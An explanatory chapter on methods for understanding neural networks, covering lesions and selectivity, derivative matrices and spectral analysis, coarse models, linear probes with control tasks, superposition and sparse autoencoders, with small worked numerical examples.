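# Ways of understanding neural networks: probing units, analysing derivative matrices and building coarse models

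## What can be measured in a neural network, and three ways to study it

A neural network is a system of many simple parts that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. Brains are neural networks of living cells. An artificial neural network is a computer program with a loosely similar design, and such programs now recognise images, write text and predict the shapes of proteins. Nobody writes down the rules they follow. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. For example, one small network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 plus 5 gives 2. It used a Fourier transform, a way of rewriting numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person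 would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Neuroscientists have worked on the same kind of problem for much longer, and the two fields now share many tools. Researchers can measure and disturb individual parts. They can calculate how strongly each quantity in the system changes the others, and look for structure in the results. Or they can build a simpler model that behaves the same way. Researchers use the three methods to answer different questions, and the results can give conflicting impressions of one network, even when it is small enough to check by hand.

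### Units, weights and activations

The basic part of a network is the unit, which is a single living or artificial neuron, or a single transistor if the system is a computer chip. For each input, a unit takes a value called its activation. For a living neuron this might be the number of times it fires in a second, and for an artificial one it is a number in the computer's memory. Each connection between artificial units has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how much one unit's activation counts in the sum the next unit computes.

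An artificial unit does very little. It multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, adds one more adjustable number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function:

activation = σ(w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + b)

Suppose the incoming activations are 0.5 and 2, the weights 4 and −1, and the bias 1. The total is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and the curve σ determines the unit's activation from this total. *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) gives ReLU and tanh as typical choices for σ. ReLU turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation here would be 1. The function tanh maps every total into the range from −1 to 1, and here it gives 0.76. Its graph is an S that is steep and nearly straight in the middle, with almost flat ends that cause problems later.

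The units in a feedforward network are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The hidden layers lie between the input layer and the output layer. In *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) draw a network with three inputs, seven hidden units and three outputs, meant to sort pictures of dogs, bears and humans. Even this small network has 42 weights and 10 biases. They label its hidden units "Fur", "Claw" and so on, but warn that the labels are a caricature. A real network finds patterns in its data that nobody specified, and people later recognise some of them as features. Much of the study of neural networks is about whether such labels are accurate.

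A researcher can read every weight in an artificial neural network, record every activation on any input, change any of them and run the network again. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers have nothing close to this access in biology. But this access is not enough to understand the network. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Neuroscientists have a full map of its neurons and their connections, but the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

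A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units that a researcher treats as a single quantity, for instance "the activation of unit 1 plus the activation of unit 2". A network with two hidden units has infinitely many directions, and the two units themselves are not necessarily the interesting ones.

### Loss and gradient descent

Training sets the weights. It needs examples that pair an input with the desired output, and a loss, which is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Donner and colleagues use the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between actual and desired output, averaged over the examples.

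The smallest possible network has one weight w and no curve, so output = w × input. If its only training example has input 2 and desired output 6, the loss is (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so a small increase in w lowers the loss by about 16 times that increase. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step gives w = 2.28 and a loss of 2.07. The steps shrink as w approaches 3, where the loss is zero.

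A real network may have billions of weights, and training requires the slope of the loss with respect to each one. Backpropagation finds all these slopes in one sweep from the loss back towards the input. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with two steps, z = 3x + 1 followed by L = z². At x = 1, the forward calculation gives z = 4 and L = 16. Going backwards, L changes 2z = 8 times as fast as z, and z changes 3 times as fast as x, so L changes 24 times as fast as x. Each step uses only its own slope and the value stored during the forward calculation. Backpropagation is designed for training, but researchers also use the slopes it produces to study how one part of a network affects another.

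Donner and colleagues explain that developers keep some examples back for testing because a network that fits its training examples too exactly, and so has a very low loss on them, tends to do worse on new ones.

### Derivatives, the Jacobian and the Hessian

The slope in these examples is a derivative. *Matrix Calculus (for Machine Learning and Beyond)* (Bright, Edelman and Johnson, 2025) treats a derivative as a way to predict how the output changes when the input changes slightly. For the function x² at x = 3, the derivative is 6, so raising x by 0.0001 should raise the output by about 6 × 0.0001 = 0.0006. The output actually rises from 9 to 9.00060001. The extra 0.00000001 is the error of the prediction, which grows as the change in x gets bigger.

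With several inputs, there is one derivative for each, and the list of them is the gradient. If there are also several outputs, the derivatives form a table called the Jacobian. *The Backpropagation algorithm for a math student* (2023) gives this table a row for each output and a column for each input, so each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input. A researcher can also make such a table for hidden activations or weights, showing how small changes in them affect any quantity computed from them. "Derivative matrix" is the general name for all these tables.

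A small case shows how the Hessian fits in. Let a loss depend on two weights, a and b, by the formula L = a² + ab + b². Its gradient is the pair (2a + b, a + 2b). That pair is itself a function with two inputs and two outputs, so it has a Jacobian:

| | nudge a | nudge b |
|---|---|---|
| change in the slope for a | 2 | 1 |
| change in the slope for b | 1 | 2 |

This table is the Hessian of L, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. If a rises by 0.01, the slope for a rises by 0.02 and the slope for b by 0.01, so the two weights interact. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Second Derivatives, Bilinear Maps, and Hessian Matrices*, a Hessian is always square and symmetric, whereas a Jacobian need not be square and is rarely symmetric. Symmetry here means that nudging a changes the slope for b exactly as much as nudging b by the same amount changes the slope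 for a.

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, which may be too many to store. We can still calculate the Hessian's effect on one chosen direction at a time without writing out the whole matrix.

### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

A matrix can also act on a list of numbers. The table above turns the nudge (1, 0), which raises only a, into the response (2, 1), which points in a different direction. But it turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points in the same direction and is three times as long, and it leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks are its eigenvectors, and the stretching factors are its eigenvalues. This matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1 respectively.

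The weights a and b interact, but the eigenvectors give two combinations of them that don't. One changes both weights equally in the same direction, and the other changes them equally in opposite directions. The loss has curvature 3 along the first combination and 1 along the second, and moving along either leaves the slope along the other unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent from (1, 1) cuts the loss from 3 to 1.47, while one step from (1, −1) cuts it only from 1 to 0.81. Where the gradient is zero, all-positive eigenvalues mean that the loss is at a local minimum, and a mixture of positive and negative eigenvalues means that it is at a saddle, a point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

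Eigenvectors make sense only when the nudge and the response are lists of the same kind. A Jacobian that relates 500 hidden units to 10 outputs therefore has no eigenvectors, but it does have singular vectors, which come in pairs of one input direction and one output direction. A nudge along the input direction produces a response along the paired output direction, and the size of the nudge is multiplied by a factor called the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, so the pairs act as separate channels through the matrix. The largest singular value is the size of the strongest response that a nudge of length one can produce. In the small table above, the singular vectors are the same as the eigenvectors because the matrix is symmetric and has positive eigenvalues. Spectral analysis is the common name for studying a matrix through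 its eigenvectors or singular vectors.

### Three methods and their questions

Measuring and disturbing a network's parts can show what information a part carries or what it is needed for. To find out what a part carries, the researcher records its activations over many inputs and compares them with some property of those inputs, either by simple correlation or with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the property from the activations. To find out what a part is needed for, the researcher switches it off and observes what changes. AI researchers call this ablation, and neuroscientists call it a lesion. A part that carries information isn't necessarily needed, since nothing downstream may use that information. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between what a network represents and which operations it performs on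 those representations. They also doubt that single units are the right parts to study, because networks spread one feature over several units and pack several features into one unit.

Derivative matrices show which quantities in a network affect which others. The method requires the network and a choice of inputs at which to take the derivatives. Each input gives one matrix, which can be very large, and researchers then look for structure in it, such as blocks, dominant directions and groups of quantities that change together. They don't have to guess beforehand which properties matter. Researchers can compute the derivatives exactly for an artificial network, but have to estimate them for a brain.

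A coarse model is a simpler system that leaves out most of a network's parts but keeps the behaviour of interest. It is usually meant to be qualitatively similar to the network, showing the same kinds of behaviour and changing in the same way as conditions change, without matching exact values. The forum essay *The limited upside of interpretability* argues for using coarse models in AI safety. It argues that the behaviour of a very capable AI in its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation predicts it faster than running the system. If so, fine-grained study of the internals would be unlikely to give reliable predictions. According to the essay, coarse models have a realistic chance of predicting well in new situations, though they predict fewer things.

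He and colleagues suggest seeing the three approaches in terms of levels of explanation, an idea borrowed from the neuroscientist David Marr. Their example is a cash register. At one level, it adds numbers. At the next, it follows a procedure on decimal or binary digits, and at the lowest, gears or silicon carry out that procedure. An explanation at one level does not replace an explanation at another. Coarse models are mostly close to the first level, describing what a network does, while ablation is close to the lowest, examining its physical parts. Derivative matrices fit the scheme less neatly, since they give the size of an effect but not the procedure behind it.

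### One network, studied in all three ways

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which vary independently around zero with a variance of one. It has two hidden units:

h1 = (x1 + x2)/√2  
h2 = (x1 − x2)/√2

and two outputs:

y1 = tanh(3(h1 + h2)/√2)  
y2 = (h1 − h2)/√2

Substituting the formulas for the hidden units into those for the outputs cancels most of the terms and leaves y1 = tanh(3·x1) and y2 = x2, so each output depends on only one input. A researcher who doesn't know this and has to find out by measuring gets quite different impressions from the three methods. The table gives the network's behaviour at four inputs. "Slope" is the derivative of y1 with respect to x1, and "h1 off" means the researcher has set h1 to zero.

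| x1, x2 | y1, y2 | Slope | Coarse model's y1 | y1, y2 with h1 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.995, 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0.995, −1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.995, −1 |
| 2, 3 | 0.99999, 3 | 0.00007 | 1 | −0.905, 0.5 |
| 0.1, 1 | 0.29, 1 | 2.75 | 1 | −0.874, 0.45 |

Each hidden unit's correlation with each input has a magnitude of about 0.71, so x1 and x2 each account for half of the variance of each unit. Switching off h1 changes both outputs on most inputs. The units therefore mix the inputs thoroughly, which anyone planning to remove h1 would need to know, but it would be wrong to conclude that the function the network computes does the same. In the intact network, y1 never depends on x2. Ablation obscures this because switching off h1 creates such a dependence, turning y1 into tanh(1.5(x1 − x2)). On the input (1, −1), h1 is already zero and switching it off has no effect, so a researcher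 who tested only that input would conclude that the unit is useless.

The remedy is to read directions instead of units. The direction (h1 + h2)/√2 equals x1 exactly, and a probe trained on both hidden units would find it. Setting that direction to zero sends y1 to zero and leaves y2 unchanged. The forum post *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* argues that training leaves imprints all over a network, with no reason to concentrate them in one spot, and that studying weights and activations is therefore close to hopeless. One reader replied that scattered imprints only call for a different representation of the weights, one that need not line up with particular neurons or layers. The reply is right for the two-unit network, but it is less clear how far it applies to a large one, where someone must first guess which variable to probe for and there may be no short list of guesses.

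The derivative matrix needs no such guess. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the recipe: the Jacobian of a linear layer is its weight matrix, the Jacobian of a unit-by-unit curve is a diagonal matrix of slopes, and the Jacobian of the whole chain is the product. At the input (0, 0) the slope of tanh is 1, and the product comes out as

| | nudge x1 | nudge x2 |
|---|---|---|
| change in y1 | 3 | 0 |
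| change in y2 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros off the diagonal show two separate channels, which studying the units one at a time did not reveal. The Jacobian from the hidden units to the outputs has rows (2.12, 2.12) and (0.71, −0.71), which again look mixed, but its singular values are 3 and 1, and the corresponding input directions are (h1 + h2)/√2 and (h1 − h2)/√2. Spectral analysis therefore finds the right directions in the hidden layer without anyone having to name a property to look for.

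A derivative can be misleading where tanh is nearly flat. At x1 = 2, the top-left entry of the input-output Jacobian falls from 3 to about 0.00007. A researcher who took derivatives only there would report that x1 has practically no influence on y1, yet changing x1 from 2 to −2 flips y1 from almost exactly 1 to −1. The derivative is correct, but it predicts the effect of a small change, and this change is large. Researchers usually guard against this by computing Jacobians at many inputs. Even then, the input-output Jacobian doesn't show how the hidden layer computes the outputs. A different network with h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and with outputs tanh(3·h1) and h2, has the same input-output Jacobian as this one at every input.

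The coarse model ignores the hidden layer and describes only the network's behaviour, which is that y1 is the sign of x1 and y2 copies x2. This captures in one line what the Jacobian at x1 = 2 obscured, and it is excellent for large x1. It fails near zero. At x1 = 0.1, for example, the model gives 1 but the true value is 0.29. If x1 follows a normal distribution, the model is off by more than 0.1 on roughly 38 per cent of inputs, so whether it is a good model depends on whether the small values matter. It also cannot predict the effect of switching off h1, because it does not include h1. At the input (2, 3), that ablation drives y1 to −0.905, the opposite sign from the model's answer. The same coarse model fits equally well in the other network, whose hidden units copy the inputs, but there switching off h1 sets y1 to zero and leaves y2 unchanged.

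## Recording, probing and switching off individual units

In the two-unit network, switching off one unit made an output depend on an input that normally has no effect on it. Checking the formulas showed that this result was misleading about the intact network. Researchers who study a brain or a large artificial network have no such short formulas to check, so they need to know how far they can trust recordings and lesions alone.

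The usual procedure is to record a unit's responses to many inputs of known kinds, calculate how much more strongly it responds to one kind than to the rest, then switch it off and measure how much worse the network performs.

### Selectivity and lesions

A unit is selective if it responds much more to one class of input than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with an index adapted from neuroscience:

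selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μrest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 8 on pictures of dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

The index can miss useful information. For example, a unit that averages 5 on dogs and cats and 0 on cars and boats separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its μrest is 1.67 and its selectivity is only 0.5, lower than that of the dog unit. The result also depends on which inputs the researcher presents. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which the sentences that most activated one unit shared a clear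 pattern. When the researchers switched to another dataset, the unit responded most to quite different sentences, which lacked that pattern.

Switching off an artificial unit means holding its activation at a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average harmed their image networks' performance more than setting them to zero, so they used zero. The choice seems to matter less in some newer language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two methods on sets of units and found that the resulting accuracy losses were closely correlated, with coefficients between 0.80 and 0.98.

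If performance falls when a unit is switched off, the network needed that unit for that task, on those inputs, with the rest of the network unchanged. This doesn't show what the unit computes, just as cutting a radio's power cable stops the music but doesn't show that the cable produces it.

A unit may do something important even if switching it off doesn't lower performance. Another unit might carry the same signal, so that performance falls only when both are removed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn about this redundancy in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They add that switching off a unit can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because training has already adjusted all the other weights to the unit's presence.

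### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer when they try a method on a brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers designed and understand completely. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this processor, and the Atari games console used an almost identical one.

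An earlier project had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip exactly, recording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game without a player because the simulator was too slow and had no working controls.

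The chip has a hierarchical design. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A successful method should lead a researcher towards this description.

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

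| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total number of transistors.) Each of the 186 transistors that stopped only one game is part of a simple general-purpose circuit, such as an adder, and no transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Presumably one game used that circuit while starting up and the others did not. A researcher who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain study might still announce the discovery of a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading" and expect that it would not carry over to other games.

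Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity varies with some property of the stimulus. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike, like the firing of a neuron, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some responded most at one particular brightness. But they knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they present is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because brightness and chip activity both vary between stages of the game.

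Other methods gave results that were partly right but not very informative. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, they saw rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also tested whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. With this test they correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* they missed the influence in the opposite direction. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but knowing this doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers or follows an instruction.

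Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is very different from a brain, and they advise caution about generalising from chips to brains. Neurons are noisy, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Brains work slowly but do many things in parallel, and they can often compensate for damage. However, Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can measure or change anything. Brains also have some of the features that caused trouble on the chip, such as rhythms and parts that switch between different inputs and outputs. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to think that the same methods work better on brains.

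This answer is persuasive about tuning curves, since more noise and more cells would not make a misleading correlation less misleading. The lesion result is weaker evidence against lesions in general, because starting a whole game is a very crude behaviour to test. Jonas and Kording say we would learn much more from lesions if the experimenter controlled exactly which code the chip was running. For example, if the chip were only adding, a lesion might help identify the adder.

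In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) suggests trained artificial networks as a better test case, because their units combine weighted inputs roughly as neurons do and researchers still have full access to them. Lindsay also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how such a network works. Someone who already knows that a chip contains adders may find them partly because of that knowledge. With a trained network, the researcher has to check an explanation by using it to make a prediction and testing that prediction in a new experiment.

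### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues had already checked whether a unit's selectivity is a good guide to its importance. If it were, switching off the most selective units would do the most damage. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and two larger convolutional networks to classify photographs, then switched off units in each. In the convolutional networks, they switched off a whole feature map at a time, meaning all the units that apply the same weights at different places in the picture.

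Removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one of the photograph networks, it was −0.428, so removing selective feature maps tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. In the other photograph network, trained on the large ImageNet collection, removing selective feature maps also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

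The same experiments linked dependence on single units to memorisation. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which can be learned only by memorising them. As the researchers removed units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. However, the study measured selectivity only for whole classes, such as dogs, and not for simpler features such as edges or fur.

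Leavitt and Morcos then got round the limits of lesions by changing how much selectivity a network developed during training. They added a term to the loss:

total loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In one network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy on new pictures by more than 2 per cent. In another, cutting selectivity to two fifths of its usual level did not lower accuracy, and cutting it to about a twentieth lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. Penalising selectivity in single units also reduced it in directions that combine several units, so training had not simply moved the selectivity there.

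Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a possible reason why networks develop selective units even if they can do without them. They followed an ImageNet network through its training. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell over the next few passes, except in the last group of layers, where it stayed high. Penalising selectivity from the start made the trained network less accurate, but penalising it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. In the earlier layers of the finished network, removing selective units did less harm than removing random ones. In the last group of layers it did more harm, as we would expect so close to the network's output. Selective units in the earlier layers may therefore be left over from a stage when the network needed them.

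These experiments all used image classifiers that are small by current standards, and lesions have worked better in more recent research on language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). They used 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning.

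They estimated how much each unit affects the answer, rather than looking for selective units. For each task they used pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They multiplied the change in a unit's activation between the two prompts by the derivative of the answer's score with respect to that activation. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1 per cent of units for one task with the values from the alternative prompts, and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains.

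The separation was clearest for language, at 20.4 per cent and less than 0.5 per cent, and weaker for social reasoning, at 7.9 and 2.0 per cent. The three kinds of reasoning did not separate in GPT-2, an older model that cannot solve the reasoning tasks. This makes it less likely that the groups only reflect differences in vocabulary. So researchers can use lesions to find specialised groups of units if they choose the units by their estimated effect and remove many at once.

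Removing units one at a time may show no detectable effect. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes a test on a language model with about 250,000 units of the kind under study. The median effect of removing one unit was about a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, so a ranking of single units would be mostly noise. The researchers also removed 50 groups of 100 units each. Adding up the separate effects of a group's members predicted a lower loss for every group, but removing the group raised the loss in 90 per cent of cases.

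### Superposition

Many units respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, computer code and people's names. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature gets its own direction, but there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so some overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example that stores three colours in two units. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120° apart.

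To find how much red is present, we multiply each of the two activations by the corresponding number in red's direction, add the results, and replace any negative total with zero. The same steps work for green and blue.

| Colours present | Unit 1, unit 2 | Red, green, blue read back |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
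| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single colour perfectly. Two colours present together interfere, so it recovers each at half strength, and three cancel out completely. The scheme works well as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, so few occur together.

A lesion would be misleading here. Switching off unit 1 removes red completely and reduces green and blue to three quarters of their strength. Someone who saw this might call unit 1 the red unit, although it carries part of the signal for all three colours.

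*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two sparse features that share a single dimension, which can be pictured as one taking positive values and the other negative values. A ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, can separate them almost perfectly if they rarely occur together, but a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The type of readout also affects how many units a network needs. For a single linear readout to work for every combination of features, the number of units must grow almost with the square of the number of features. With more complicated methods that search for a sparse solution, it can grow roughly in proportion to the number of features.

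A network can have polysemantic units without superposition. The two hidden units in the earlier example each mixed two inputs, but the network had only two features and their directions were at right angles. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looks at words with several meanings, such as "match" and "light". A unit that responds to every meaning of "match" may just be responding to the word itself, in which case it isn't a sign of superposition. In a lesion test on GPT-2, the researchers removed units that respond to one meaning of a word. The model became worse at predicting sentences with that meaning but hardly changed on sentences with the other. Removing the same number of units that don't distinguish between the meanings had little effect on either.

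We know the features in the colour example because somebody chose them, but the features of a trained network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore have to estimate them from the activations or weights.

### Linear probes and control tasks

If a feature is spread over many units, a researcher can look for its direction with a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, the probe calculates a probability p from the activations h:

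p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, like the one an ordinary unit computes. Suppose two units have activations 2 and 1, the probe's weights are 1.5 and −1, and b is −0.5. The total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. The researcher trains w and b on labelled examples, without changing the network, and then tests the probe on new examples. The weights w give the direction in activation space along which the probe measures h.

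A probe's high accuracy doesn't prove that the network has computed the property, because the probe may have learned the task itself. For example, a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on could learn that "walk" is usually a verb by recognising the word, without using any information about the sentence's grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for this. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label and uses that label wherever the word appears. If "walk" gets the label "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence. A second probe then learns these labels. Since they have nothing to do with grammar, its accuracy shows how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

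selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting a language model was about 94.3 per cent accurate on the real labels and 74.5 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity was 19.8 points. This is a different quantity from the selectivity of a unit. The probe could also learn arbitrary labels for most words, which makes its accuracy on the real labels less impressive than it looks alone. Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with several layers and had higher selectivity. The probes with several layers were more accurate on a harder task, working out which words in a sentence depend on which.

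Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Activations often identify the word, and the random label depends only on the word, so the network may be supplying much of the information the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label every time, while in English it can be a noun or a verb. This makes the task unnaturally simple, and the best strategy for it is pure memorisation.

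Researchers now adapt the control to the specific shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying activations from language models' step-by-step reasoning into other runs. Some of these activations helped the model reach the right answer, and the researchers trained probes to predict which ones would. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. Position alone can't explain the real probes' scores, because all 50 beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

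### Information that is present but not used

Even a probe that passes its control shows only that the activations contain the information. The network might not use it. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. A claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

But that test can also mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. We can reproduce it with two units. Unit u is 2 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, but no later part of the network uses it. Unit v is 0 for every ordinary text, and the output copies v. The network therefore does not use the fact that a text is French.

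Suppose a researcher studies the direction (u + v)/√2. Its value is 1.41 for French texts and 0 for others, so a probe on it is perfectly accurate. When the researcher sets this direction to its French value on an English text, both units change from 0 to 1, and so does the output, because it copies v. The edit has created a route from u's information to the output that never operates on ordinary texts, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to respond to French.

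A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the network doesn't use a feature when it does. If the network uses two copies of the feature, removing one may change nothing. So the researcher has to check whether later parts of the network use the feature on ordinary inputs, and whether other pathways could do the same job.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe finds only properties that somebody has thought of and labelled. To look for directions without using labels, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder, which is a second, smaller network, on the original network's activations.

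The researcher records the activations h on a large number of inputs. An encoder turns each h into a list z, which usually has more entries than h has units, with most of them at zero. Each entry in z has its own direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by its entry, adds up the results and adds a constant b, to give a reconstruction of h. With the directions as the columns of a table D, the reconstruction is b + Dz, and a common loss is

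loss = ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

averaged over the recorded activations. The first term measures how badly the reconstruction fits. The second penalises large and numerous entries, and λ sets the balance between the two. After training, a researcher can examine the few active entries in z instead of all the units in h.

In the colour example, suppose the autoencoder has the three colour directions, b is zero and λ is 0.2. When red and green are both present, entries of 1 for red and 1 for green reconstruct the activations exactly, with a penalty of 0.4. This is better than the simple readout, which gave 0.5 for each. But if the autoencoder also has a direction halfway between red and green, it can reconstruct the same activations with a single entry of 1, for a penalty of 0.2. If red and green often occur together, the autoencoder may learn this mixed direction,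 even though the original features were red and green.

Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a low loss shows good reconstruction and sparsity, but doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the network's real features. They describe how an autoencoder can fail by splitting one concept among several entries or folding a broad concept into a more specialised one. An entry at zero therefore doesn't prove that its concept is absent.

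The penalty also makes entries too small. If only red is present, the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 0.9 instead of the true value of 1. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries, but their results depend heavily on that number. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test on artificial data with 128 known features, in which this kind of autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of the features when it kept 20 entries and 23.4 per cent when it kept 50.

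Once a direction seems to have a meaning, a researcher can test it by changing the direction's entry in z. If z′ is the edited list, adding D(z′ − z) to h makes the intended change and leaves everything else in h alone. This is better than replacing h with the edited reconstruction, because the reconstruction is never perfect and its errors would also affect the result.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes lesions of this kind in GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Some autoencoder directions respond to a particular name. When that name was the right answer, removing one of these directions reduced the model's preference for it by an average of 0.67, from an average of 3.71. The removal had almost no effect on other sentences. The directions contribute to the answer, but the model mostly doesn't depend on them, since it was still right 98 per cent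 of the time after fifteen were removed together.

### The practical record of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders attracted a lot of interest in 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since compared them more carefully with simpler alternatives. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving work on the method lower priority. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, they had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The commentary concludes that research of this kind has produced almost no practical return. It recommends working with patterns across many units instead, an approach its author uses in their own research.

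The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues reports more mixed results. On a benchmark for making a language model answer in a chosen language, a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3, while a much simpler method scored 84.5. The simpler method uses the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts as a direction. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder itself may not account for the whole gap.

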